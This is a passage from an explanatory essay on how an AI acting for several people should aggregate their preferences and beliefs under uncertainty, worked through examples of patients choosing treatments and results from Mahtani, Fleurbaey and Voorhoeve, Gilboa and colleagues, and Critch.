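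People can also agree for the same reasons and still mislead someone who defers to them. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose the urn holds nine black balls for every white one, and an observer asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, so that the total is odd with a probability of 0.9. Someone who drew a black ball will think the total is probably even. If both say "odd", both must have drawn white balls, and the total is two. The observer should then be certain that the total is even, although both people think it is probably odd.

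An AI that questions the two people separately is in the observer's position. But if they hear each other's answers, they can work out the total themselves and will change their minds. To defer to them, the AI could pass the answers on.

### Preferences that depend on a description

The philosopher Anna Mahtani raises a different problem in *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. A doctor named Penelope has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either of them, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. The receptionist tells Penelope that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is running late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but she doesn't know whether Alice is Ms Smith or Ms Jones, and considers both equally likely. She can give the whole dose to whoever arrived first, or split it between the two.

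| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit if the first to arrive gets the dose | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected benefit if Penelope splits it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Penelope can think of the same two patients as Alice and Belinda or as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. If she thinks of them by their first names, both do better when the first to arrive gets the dose, but if she thinks of them by their surnames, one gains and the other loses.

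Mahtani shows that this problem arises in almost any decision under uncertainty that affects more than one person. Suppose Penelope has tossed a coin but not looked at it. She can call one patient "Frank", meaning Chris if the coin landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and call the other "Fred". Someone who has seen the coin could tell her so much about Frank that she ends up knowing him better than she knows either Chris or Dom, so there seems to be little reason to count only the patients' real names.

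One of the two obvious ways to repair the principle is to follow it whenever everyone expects to gain under at least one description. Mahtani proves that this almost always amounts to maximising the total. For example, suppose giving the kidney to Ana yields 1 for her and 0 for Ben, while treating both yields 0.45 each. If an unseen coin determines which patient is "Frank" and which is "Fred", then Frank and Fred each have an expected benefit of 0.5 from the gift to Ana, which is more than 0.45. The AI would therefore have to give her the kidney, although Ben would certainly object.

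Mahtani prefers to require that everyone expects to gain however they are described. This removes the conflict between tossing a coin for the kidney and treating both patients, because the AI can also describe the patients as the winner and the loser of the toss, and the loser would be better off with the treatment. The requirement doesn't remove the conflict for an AI that adds up square roots if both patients would get 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Both patients then get the same outcome, so each expects 0.5 from the gamble under any description, compared with 0.45 from the treatment.

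The stricter reading has a serious problem. In one of Mahtani's cases, Martha can have 4 for certain or toss a coin for 9 on heads and 0 on tails, which is worth 4.5 on average. Neil has 15 whatever happens. Only Martha has anything at stake, so it seems that the AI should let her gamble. But the strict reading also counts the person who is Neil if the coin lands heads and Martha if it lands tails. That person's expected benefit is 7.5 if Martha gambles and 9.5 if she doesn't. So on this reading, Neil's existence is enough to remove the AI's obligation to follow Martha. Mahtani takes such results to help egalitarians, who no longer break the principle in cases like this. These results could equally be a reason to reject the strict reading, since it removes the requirement to defer where deference is easiest to accept.

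Her argument also uses the decision-maker's probabilities, whereas ex ante deference concerns what people themselves prefer. Ana knows which patient she is, so she can say whether she wants R for herself, whatever the AI calls her. An AI that asks people therefore avoids most of the difficulty, but it is a real problem for an AI that has to calculate expected benefits for people it can't ask and knows only as entries in a database.

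### Deciding as one would with full information

The main argument for ex post deference is Fleurbaey's thought experiment about the all-knowing adviser who shares the AI's ranking of outcomes. The idea behind it, which we can call the omniscience principle, is that if the AI can work out what such an adviser would recommend, it should do that.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve develop this idea in a case about two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger called Teresa can prevent this with one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. The second gives one boy perfect sight (1) and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), with each boy equally likely to be the lucky one. The second medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian who cared about only one of them would choose it.

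Teresa cares about equality. If she knew that Adam would be the one with perfect sight, she would prefer to give both boys 0.8, and she would do the same if it were Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve ask whether she could justify the riskier medicine by pointing out that both guardians want it. They approach this in stages:

1. Suppose that Teresa knows that the riskier medicine will favour Adam, but Bill's guardian doesn't. She can't justify it to Bill by citing his guardian's approval, which he gave only because he didn't know.
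2. Suppose that Teresa doesn't know either, but could easily find out. She should find out, and if she doesn't, the guardian's approval is still no excuse.
3. Now suppose that she can't find out. She still knows that one boy will do badly, that a fully informed guardian of that boy would object, and that she would side with that guardian whichever boy it was. She already knows what she would do with full information, so she should do it now.

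The third step is the controversial one. In the earlier steps Teresa has the missing fact or could get it, while in the third nobody has it. The guardians haven't overlooked anything and have taken the uncertainty into account. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right that Teresa doesn't need to know which boy will lose if knowing wouldn't change her choice.

They also limit the argument. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the riskier medicine if she knew it would work well for him and the safer one if she knew it wouldn't. She can't tell in advance which she would choose with full information, so the principle doesn't apply, and they have no objection to following Adam's expected interests. The same is true if both boys would always end up equally well off. So this argument gives an AI assistant no reason to overrule a user's choice between a gamble and a sure thing when that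 choice affects nobody else.

### Paternalism and the AI's own ranking

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made Adam and Bill children to set questions of autonomy aside. If the two were adults who knew the odds, both would ask for the riskier medicine, and refusing them would look paternalistic.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that it isn't clear that deferring to imperfectly informed preferences promotes people's autonomy. This goes too far, because nobody who chooses an operation or a pension knows how it will turn out, and we don't usually think this takes away their right to choose. They also reply that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make. Teresa owns the ingredients, so she takes nothing from Adam or Bill by deciding how to use them. This second reply is more convincing, but it applies only to someone in Teresa's position.

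Another problem is that the omniscience principle doesn't specify how the AI should rank outcomes. It makes choices consistent with a ranking, however good or bad that ranking is. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve stipulate that Teresa is right to prefer a utility of 0.8 for each boy to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. If she added up utilities instead, she would prefer the unequal outcome, 1.65 to 1.6, and an omniscient adviser with the same ranking would recommend the riskier medicine.

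The best argument against ex post deference is that Ana and Ben agree about the intervention but disagree about how to rank the outcomes, and the AI uses its own ranking to overrule them. That ranking may come from the AI's developers or from patterns in its training data, and Ana and Ben may never have accepted it. Any AI that serves several people needs some such ranking for cases where they disagree, but it doesn't follow that the ranking should take priority when they agree.

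Mongin adds that people can also agree about outcomes for opposed reasons. Suppose the bridge is certain to destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect but dislike the second, because they fear that the poor will demand more say in politics once their lives improve. Sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both want the bridge. Mongin thinks the observer needn't defer to them here either, and if he is right, ex post deference is no safer than ex ante deference.

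But both groups in the bridge case know what the bridge will do and will still be glad of it once it is built, whereas one of the men in the duel will die because he was wrong about his chances. An AI that rejected agreement even without uncertainty would have to approve people's motives before doing what they all wanted, and it is hard to see how that could still count as deference.

### Verdicts that flip

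Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, found a more technical problem. They consider a group whose members maximise expected utility with different probabilities and utilities, and who use an ex post method to reach a joint decision. Describing the same situation in more detail should not change any member's preferences between the options, but it can reverse the group's preference, which may keep reversing with further detail.

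Mongin and Pivato explain that an outcome in one description is an uncertain option in a more detailed one. This can lead to a reversal, as in Ana and Ben's case. Suppose the AI begins with a crude model that treats "both patients take R" and "both patients take S" as outcomes. Ana and Ben each value the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.6. The totals are 1.8 and 1.2, so the AI chooses R.

It then adds the question of whether the disease works by E. The total for R is now 1 in either state, so it chooses S.

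Next, it describes "partial relief" in more detail. Suppose that S relieves one patient by 0.65 and the other by only 0.15, depending on how their bodies break down the drug. Ana is 90% sure that she will get the greater relief, and Ben is 90% sure that he will. Each still expects 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6 from S, so the earlier figure was the correct value of S to each of them. But the total is now 0.8 in every state, and the AI goes back to R.

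| What the AI's model includes | Total for R | Total for S | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only which intervention they take | 1.8 | 1.2 | R |
| Also whether the disease works by E | 1 | 1.2 | S |
| Also whom S relieves more | 1 | 0.8 | R |

If both patients were too pessimistic about some further detail, the total for S could rise above 1 and the AI would change its choice again. Nobody has learned anything, and both patients have wanted R throughout. *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* extends the finding to a wide class of ex post methods, including any whose choices are Pareto optimal. With one further condition, the group's choice between two options reverses infinitely many times.

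The flips show how easily an AI can be wrong about what an omniscient adviser would say. They don't refute the omniscience principle, since an adviser who knew everything would have no details left to add. With the second model, the AI would have concluded too early that the adviser must recommend S in any case, when the figure of 0.6 still included the patients' own optimistic guesses. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid this by using the preferences of an ideally rational person with all the relevant information, but an AI that asks real patients how much they value partial relief also gets their guesses.

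A defender of ex post deference could reply that the AI should keep adding detail to its description of each outcome until nothing people care about remains uncertain. This may be nearly possible when the outcome is, say, the number of years each patient survives in good health. But Mongin finds the objection powerful in general, because no outcome is really final. Until the description is complete, whoever decides how much detail goes into the AI's model may also be deciding which intervention Ana and Ben get.

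### Are attitudes to risk more like beliefs or tastes?

So far, the case for overruling people has been strongest where they make a mistake. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, apply this distinction to trade. Most people accept that two traders should be free to make an exchange that is motivated by different tastes, since tastes cannot be wrong, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

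Ana and Ben's agreement about the mild and strong drugs looks much more like an exchange based on tastes. If a nurse had given the strong drug to Ana, who is cautious, and the mild one to Ben, they would happily have swapped. Both know the odds and have taken them into account. People make similar exchanges when they buy insurance from someone who is more willing to bear a risk.

One way to test the difference is to imagine that Ana and Ben tell each other everything they know. With R, each might realise that the other's doctor is just as good as their own, and both might move to a probability of 0.5. They would then expect 0.5 from R and 0.6 from S, and both would ask for S. Mongin mentions a theorem by Robert Aumann that supports this. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities become common knowledge between them, the updated probabilities must be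 equal. With the drugs, Ana and Ben could share everything they know and still want to swap. They could also still want to toss a coin for the kidney, which the AI opposes only because it cares about equality.

Those who think that only one attitude to risk is reasonable may regard Ana's caution as a mistake too. But this may not settle the question. No fact about the disease could correct her caution, and people dispute whether it is a mistake at all, whereas Ana and Ben certainly can't both be right about E.

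The other reason is that the full-information argument applies equally to both conflicts. If Ana and Ben knew whether the strong drug would work, one of them would object to the option they both now prefer. Ana would want the strong drug for herself if it would work, and Ben would want the mild drug if it wouldn't. An AI that adds up welfare would side with the person who objected if switching the drugs caused a delay, just as it would side with whichever patient R was going to disappoint.

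Whether the two conflicts deserve the same answer therefore depends on whether an AI may overrule people because they are ignorant, or only because they are in error. Ignorance alone seems too weak a reason. Ana and Ben know that they can't predict whether the strong drug will work, and they have chosen with that in mind. With R, however, each thinks there is only a 10% chance of being the one who gets nothing, although one of them certainly will. An AI therefore has a much better case for setting aside agreement that depends on opposed beliefs than agreement that depends on attitudes to risk. It would have a further reason if it also had better evidence about E than either patient. Even then, it should first tell each of them what the other believes, since this alone may change what they ask for.

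### Strangers, officials and agents

The answer also depends on whom the AI is acting for. Teresa is a stranger with her own resources, and nobody has asked her to represent Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their conclusions are more speculative for cases less like hers. If each person has given the decision-maker the job of promoting his expected interests, they accept that the decision-maker may well have good reason to do what both prefer.

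They discuss a real case in which these roles overlap. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties because it judged that the expected downsides for each woman, such as harm from testing, slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have prevented some early deaths, so it would have helped those who would otherwise end up worst off.

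Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think a woman's doctor, as her agent, should not advise screening that worsens her prospects. But they think the members of the Task Force are also public officials, with a duty to distribute health fairly. Suppose the officials could take money from services that bring each woman a modest benefit and use it to make screening less burdensome. Each woman's prospects might be slightly worse overall than with no screening and no cuts, but fewer women would die young. In that case, the officials would have a reason to go against what every woman would prefer for herself.

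An AI could be in either position. If it advises one woman about her own health, it is in the doctor's position, and an argument about fair distribution does not justify recommending something she can expect to regret. If a health service uses it to plan screening for a whole population, it is closer to the Task Force. The full-information argument applies there only if the service has the right to decide how to use the resources and a duty to distribute them fairly. The service must also have adopted the AI's ranking of outcomes and be able to defend it to the public. Otherwise, the AI would be overruling people by a standard that nobody had the authority to impose on them.

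Mongin, like Gilboa and colleagues, also considers an outside judge. The organisation in the bridge story has to decide whether to spend its own money, and society has to decide whether it can justify a duel. An AI that Ana and Ben have hired together isn't an outsider in this sense. If they are entitled to choose their own treatment, it can warn them that one of them must be wrong about E, show each the other's evidence, and carry out their request if they both still want R. A hospital's AI that controls the only supply of R has more freedom to refuse, because Ana and Ben's agreement doesn't by itself give them a claim to the drug.

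## Can a weaker condition avoid the conflict?

An AI could respect statewise dominance and still follow some of the preferences that people share over options, leaving out agreements like Ana and Ben's about R. Economists have proposed several weaker conditions of this kind, mostly for cases where people hold opposed beliefs. Below, Ana's probability of E is again 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1.

### Deferring only where people agree on the probabilities

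In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa and colleagues call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Their *restricted Pareto condition* applies unanimity only to lotteries, requiring society to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is.

S is a lottery because everyone knows its outcome. R isn't, because Ana gives the outcome (1, 0) a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. The condition therefore doesn't apply directly to the comparison between R and S.

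This condition still restricts the AI's beliefs surprisingly tightly. If everyone, including the AI, maximises expected utility, the AI meets the condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The proof for beliefs starts with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half. Suppose one option yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, while another does the reverse. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the AI must be too. If the AI prefers x to y, it must then also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to other events.

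With equal weights, the AI's probability of E is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. It still chooses S, which has an expected total of 1.2, compared with 1 for the alternative. Gilboa and colleagues report that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already noticed such reversals among experts, in which every expert prefers one option but their average utilities and average probabilities together favour another. Raiffa thought it correct to go by the averages.

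But the theorem doesn't fix the weights. An AI could take both its utilities and its beliefs from Ana alone, and it would then choose R. The weights on beliefs can also be negative. An AI that gave E a probability of 0.95 would be more confident than either patient, but it would still meet the condition, because 0.95 = 1.0625 × 0.9 − 0.0625 × 0.1. The AI's belief is a true average only if the weights are positive, and Gilboa and colleagues mention further conditions that make them so.

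The condition also needs many events on which people agree. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016) note in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* that there may be too few when the number of states is finite. If the only two states are that the disease works by E and that it doesn't, no option whose outcome depends on E is a lottery. The condition then covers only options whose outcome is certain, and it doesn't limit the AI's beliefs.

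Even agreement on probabilities can mislead an AI. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the condition can go against what everyone would prefer if they pooled their private information. Suppose a disease has three possible causes. Ana's doctor has ruled out cause 3, Ben's doctor has ruled out cause 1, and each patient thinks the remaining two are equally likely. A drug fully cures both patients if the cause is 1 or 3 and does nothing if it is 2. If a full cure is worth 1 and no effect is worth 0, both expect 0.5 from the drug, so they prefer it to a treatment that gives each of them 0.4 for certain. If they pooled their information, they would learn that the cause is 2 and prefer the treatment.

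Because the patients agree on the drug's chances, the drug counts as a lottery, and an AI that averages their beliefs chooses it. But the two doctors have together ruled out causes 1 and 3, so the drug is useless. The AI could have worked this out from the zeros in the patients' probabilities, which it needs to know anyway to apply the condition.

Related conditions also lead to averaging. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and proves this equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society may keep a set of beliefs, each a weighted average of people's own. An AI that counts Ana's and Ben's utilities equally would still choose S.

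### Looking for one belief that everyone could share

People can disagree about the odds and still have a good reason to make a deal. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million investment if it fails. Agnes puts the chance of success at 0.9 but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts it at 0.3, but he is risk-neutral and invests the $1 million in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on the chance of success, whether at Agnes's figure or Barry's.

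The restricted Pareto condition doesn't cover this deal, because Agnes and Barry disagree about its chances. The *no-betting* condition does. It requires the AI to prefer f to g if:

- everyone whom the choice might affect prefers f, given their own beliefs;
- some single set of probabilities would lead all of them to prefer f.

R fails the second test because no single probability of E would make both patients prefer it. But if S were worth just 0.4 to each patient, both would prefer R at a probability of 0.5. The AI would then have to choose R, even though neither patient's actual belief is close to 0.5.

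A theorem in the same paper shows why the condition does not conflict with statewise dominance. A suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, f has the higher weighted total in at least one state. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, R has the lower total in both states, so no shared belief can support it. More generally, the no-betting condition never requires an AI that adds up weighted utilities to choose f when it ranks g's outcome higher in every state.

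The AI can also apply the second test using only people's utilities, which is useful if people might misreport their beliefs to get their way. And an agreement that fails the test shows that people have different beliefs. A bookmaker who knew Ana and Ben's utilities could infer from their request for R that she thinks E is likely and he doesn't. The bookmaker could then offer them opposite sides of an even bet on E and charge both a small fee.

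The condition's weakness is that the shared belief can be one that nobody finds plausible. Suppose the AI's model includes a third state, in which R cures everyone, and Ana and Ben both consider this state impossible.

| | Disease works by E | Disease does not work by E | R cures everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| S | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |

If the three states were equally likely, each patient would expect 0.67 from R and 0.6 from S. A single belief now supports R for every patient, so the condition requires the AI to choose R. But an AI that thinks the miracle has a probability below 0.2 would still expect a higher total from S.

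Gilboa and colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that people who disagree so sharply may all be wrong, even about what they agree on. That is reasonable if the third state is a real possibility that both patients have overlooked. But they concede that the condition requires care in choosing the states. Whoever builds the AI's model could make the AI defer to almost any request by adding a state in which a miracle occurs.

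### Checking every reasonable belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, stay closer to what people believe. They begin with a $100 bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson over whether a pillow has a natural filling. Joe puts the chance at 90% and Bob at 10%. To settle the bet they must cut the pillow open, and the winner must spend $50 on a new one. Each expects to gain $35, but together they will be $50 poorer whoever wins.

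Brunnermeier and colleagues count every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable. One option is *belief-neutral inferior* to another if its expected total welfare is lower under every reasonable belief. For Ana and Ben, the reasonable probabilities of E run from 0.1 to 0.9, and R has lower expected total welfare than S at all of them, so R is inferior. This criterion gives the AI a reason to choose S, whereas the no-betting condition only removes the requirement to prefer R.

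Their argument also answers the objection that Ana and Ben's choice harms nobody but themselves. If Ana is right about E, choosing R over S raises her expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers Ben's from 0.6 to 0.1. So by her own belief, she is asking to gain 0.3 while Ben loses 0.5, and by his, Ben is asking to gain 0.3 while Ana loses 0.5. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this an externality, although a footnote says that one of them disagrees with this use of the word.

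A miracle that nobody believes in can't affect this test, because it has a probability of 0 under every reasonable belief. The drawback is that the test often gives no answer. Suppose that R also brings Ana half a recovery if the disease doesn't work by E, so that its outcome in that state is (0.5, 1). Both patients still prefer it to S. The expected totals are:

| Probability of E | Original R | R with extra help for Ana | S |
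|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Ben's belief) | 1 | 1.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 (Ana's belief) | 1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

The improved R is better than S under Ben's belief and worse under Ana's, so neither option is belief-neutral inferior. An AI that gives equal weight to the patients' beliefs and utilities would choose the improved R. The no-betting condition also requires this choice, because at a probability of 0.3 Ana's expected utility would be 0.65 and Ben's 0.7.

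Brunnermeier and colleagues apply their criterion only when the planner is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They also point out that Joe and Bob might have enjoyed the bet, and that a planner could ask them. An AI should likewise ask Ana and Ben why they want R. If Ana would be glad to take part in a medical experiment whatever the result, the AI is wrong about her utilities.

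Hayashi and Lombardi allow people to be held responsible for their beliefs to different degrees. In one of their rules, the AI assigns each person a range of probabilities and uses the least favourable one to value each option for that person. It then combines these values, giving extra weight to whoever is worse off. If Ana's range contains only her own 0.9, the AI holds her fully responsible for her belief and values R at 0.9 for her. If her range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the AI values R at only 0.1 for her. With a matching range for Ben, the AI chooses R whenever R is worth more than 0.6 to each patient at the least favourable probability. However, someone has to decide how wide the ranges should be, and an AI that chooses R still ranks S's outcome higher in both states.

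### Mixing the two kinds of deference

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, combine the two requirements into one weaker condition. If everyone finds f at least as good as g, and the AI ranks f's outcome at least as high as g's in every state, then the AI must rank f at least as high as g. Anyone who accepts either ex ante deference or statewise dominance in a similar form has to accept this condition, but it doesn't apply to R and S, where the two requirements conflict.

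Together with several axioms of expected utility theory, the condition leads to a mixture of the two approaches:

V(f) = w × (weighted sum of people's expected utilities, using their own beliefs) + (1 − w) × (the AI's expected utility, using its own beliefs)

The number w lies between 0 and 1. If it is above 0, the AI's own utility must also be a weighted sum of people's utilities. If Ana and Ben count equally, R scores 1.8w + (1 − w) = 1 + 0.8w, while S scores 1.2. The AI therefore chooses R only if w is above 0.25.

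Ceron and Vergopoulos defend the mixture with a case in which overruling everyone looks less attractive. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next test. Each child pessimistically estimates a one-third chance of coming first, so each expects 2.7 years of study from the test and prefers the certain three. But the test always leads to eight years of study in total and the two degrees to only six, so an AI that added up years would insist on the test. The mixture selects the two degrees if w is above 0.75. If each man in the duel thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, the mixture also rules out the duel when w is below about 0.95.

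The AI still sometimes violates each requirement. Suppose w is 0.5, so that R scores 1.4. If S is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 to each patient, the AI chooses R, although it ranks S's outcome higher in both states. If S is worth between 0.7 and 0.9, the AI chooses S, although both patients prefer R. Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that, when beliefs differ, the AI fully satisfies ex ante deference only if w is 1, and statewise dominance only if w is 0. Both results assume that people's tastes are sufficiently varied. Fleurbaey similarly criticizes earlier mixtures of ex ante and ex post criteria, which he says combine the drawbacks of both.

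The theory does not determine w. Ceron and Vergopoulos show that the formula amounts to treating the AI as one more member of the group. If its own evaluation had the same weight as each patient's, w would be two thirds and R would win. But someone would have to justify giving the AI a vote to Ana and Ben, even if equal weights may look natural for two patients and an AI.

### Conflicts about equality

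These conditions do little to resolve conflicts about equality, because the people involved may already agree on the odds, as Ana and Ben do when they want to toss a coin for the kidney. For such cases, Fleurbaey proposes the *expected equally distributed equivalent*. For each state, the AI finds the level that, if everyone had it, it would consider exactly as good as the outcome in that state. It then averages these levels over the states, using its own probabilities. If the AI ranks outcomes by adding square roots, the equal equivalent of (a, b) is ((√a + √b) / 2)².

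| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the kidney | (1, 0), equivalent 0.25 | (0, 1), equivalent 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin for both to recover | (1, 1), equivalent 1 | (0, 0), equivalent 0 | 0.5 |
| Treat both | (0.45, 0.45), equivalent 0.45 | (0.45, 0.45), equivalent 0.45 | 0.45 |

The AI still refuses to toss a coin to decide who gets the kidney, but it lets the patients gamble when the outcome will be the same for each of them, which the ex-post egalitarian rule did not allow.

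Fleurbaey derives the criterion from three weak assumptions. The AI respects statewise dominance, and it follows unanimous preferences when there is no uncertainty. It also follows people's shared preference between gambles that would leave them all equally well off in every state. Statewise dominance lets the AI replace each outcome with an equally good one in which everyone is equally well off. Everyone then faces the same gamble, and under the last assumption the AI ranks such gambles by their expected utility.

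Some versions of the criterion allow more deference. For example, an AI could give two thirds of the weight to whoever is worse off and one third to whoever is better off. It would then also follow unanimous preferences between gambles that can't change who is better off. It would still refuse the toss for the kidney, because the toss scores only 0.33.

One problem is that when a gamble affects only one person, whether the AI allows it can depend on how well off other people are. Suppose Ana can have 0.45 for certain or toss a coin for 1 or 0. If she were the only patient, the AI would let her gamble, since the gamble's expected value is 0.5. Now suppose Ben is also a patient and will have 0.45 whatever she does. With square roots, her gamble scores about 0.41 and the certain option 0.45, so the AI refuses. If Ben were going to have 0 instead, the gamble would score 0.125 and the certain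 option 0.1125, so the AI would let her gamble.

Fleurbaey points out that in real life the people who face no risk are the dead, so the AI might need to know how well off past generations were before it could approve a gamble today. It could ignore those generations, but then its verdict would depend on when it evaluated the gamble, which Fleurbaey considers a serious failure of rationality.

He also proves that the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose an AI respects statewise dominance and follows the preferences of any group whose members all face the same risk, provided that everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected by the choice. Then it must essentially rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities, so it can't give separate weight to equality.

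### Why the conflict over risk remains

When people share probabilities, the no-betting condition is essentially ordinary ex ante deference, and restricted Pareto applies to every option. So neither removes the conflict over the mild and strong drugs. Restricted Pareto applies because both ways of distributing the drugs are lotteries. The no-betting condition is met because everyone accepts the 50% chance for the strong drug, and given that belief both patients want the drug that suits them. If switching the drugs causes a delay, statewise dominance still requires an AI that adds up welfare to refuse the switch. The theorems don't apply here, because they assume that everyone maximises expected utility, and patients who follow Buchak's rule don't.

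Other proposals favor one kind of deference over the other. When an AI that measures total welfare applies the belief-neutral criterion, it has only one belief to check. Under that belief, f, the option that both patients want, has an expected total of 1.8 after the delay, and g has a total of 2, so the AI overrules the patients. The mixture formula can also combine the patients' risk-weighted values with the AI's expected total, although Ceron and Vergopoulos's theorem doesn't cover this. The AI would then choose f if w were above about 0.22, and it would again violate statewise dominance.

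Newer work still focuses on beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on Brunnermeier and colleagues' approach to study which belief a planner should choose when she worries that people's beliefs are misspecified. Nakamura's 2025 theorem concerns how plausible people find different probabilities. Neither issue arises in the example of the two drugs, because everyone knows the odds.

An AI could try to copy the no-betting idea by looking for a single attitude to risk under which everyone would prefer the option. After the delay, Ana prefers f only if a 50% chance gets a weight below 0.45, and Ben only if it gets a weight above 0.55. No single attitude to risk meets both conditions, so the AI would no longer have to choose f.

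But the original reason for the test doesn't apply here, because Ana can be cautious and Ben bold without either being mistaken. The test could also count against ordinary insurance.

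## What happens to people's influence as the AI learns?

As an AI makes many choices for people over the years, it will learn that some of them were right about the world and others wrong. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved that if such an AI follows a policy that suits everyone as well as possible at the start, it must later give more weight to the wishes of whoever predicted its observations better. *Servant of Many Masters*, by Critch and Stuart Russell, presents the same theorem.

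### The model and the theorem

Two principals build or buy an AI together and agree on its policy before it starts. A policy is a plan for what the AI will do after every possible series of observations, and it may include random choices. Its results depend on uncertain facts, so a policy is an option in the sense used so far.

Critch models the AI's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step in an environment it knows only through its observations. Each principal has their own utilities and probabilities for how the environment works and what the AI will observe. The principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

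According to the theorem, a policy that is Pareto optimal in the principals' own judgement maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities at every step. Each expected utility uses that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the AI has seen. Each weight is the principal's starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the AI's observations so far. These probabilities are conditional on the AI's actions, so nobody gains weight by predicting what the AI will do.

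If the principals share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability. Their relative weights then never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

### Where the shift comes from

Suppose that Ana and Ben's AI has a drug that works whatever causes their disease. A full course brings one patient a full recovery, worth 1, while half a course is worth 0.6 to each. Before using the drug, the AI will run a test that shows for certain whether the disease works by E. Ana's probability of E is still 0.9 and Ben's 0.1. The result has no bearing on how well the drug works, but it still determines who gets it:

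1. The AI can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer Ana and Ben form a shape without dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum. A Pareto optimal policy must therefore maximise a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. Suppose that the weights are equal.
2. Let a and b be Ana's and Ben's utilities if the test shows E, and a′ and b′ their utilities if it doesn't. The sum is

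   0.5 · (0.9a + 0.1a′) + 0.5 · (0.1b + 0.9b′) = (0.45a + 0.05b) + (0.05a′ + 0.45b′)

3. What the AI does after seeing E affects only the bracket with a and b, so it should make that bracket as large as possible. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights in it are 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben.

With these weights, a full course for Ana scores 0.9, sharing scores 0.6 and a full course for Ben scores 0.1, so Ana gets the drug. If the test rules out E, the weights reverse and Ben gets it.

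For starting weights w₁ and w₂ and any series of observations o, Ana's new weight is:

w₁ · P₁(o) / [w₁ · P₁(o) + w₂ · P₂(o)]

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The AI acts as if a coin toss had decided whether it is in a world that works as Ana believes, where only her utilities count, or one that works as Ben believes, where only his count. Its observations are evidence about which world it is in. Critch calls the coin a fiction because nothing in the model connects the truth about the environment with whose wishes deserve to be satisfied.

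A more natural reading is that the AI is settling a bet. Ana and Ben each accept a worse result in the case they think unlikely for a better one in the case they expect. If half a course were worth more than 0.9 to each, neither would want this bet, and the AI would share the drug even with the shifted weights.

### Many observations

How far the weights move depends on what people disagree about. Suppose the test for E is right only 80% of the time, as both patients know, and the AI repeats it. If every result points to E, the weights change as follows:

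| Results pointing to E | Probability Ana gave this | Probability Ben gave this | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Ana's weight approaches 0.9 and stops there, because the patients disagree about a single fact and will eventually both be convinced of it.

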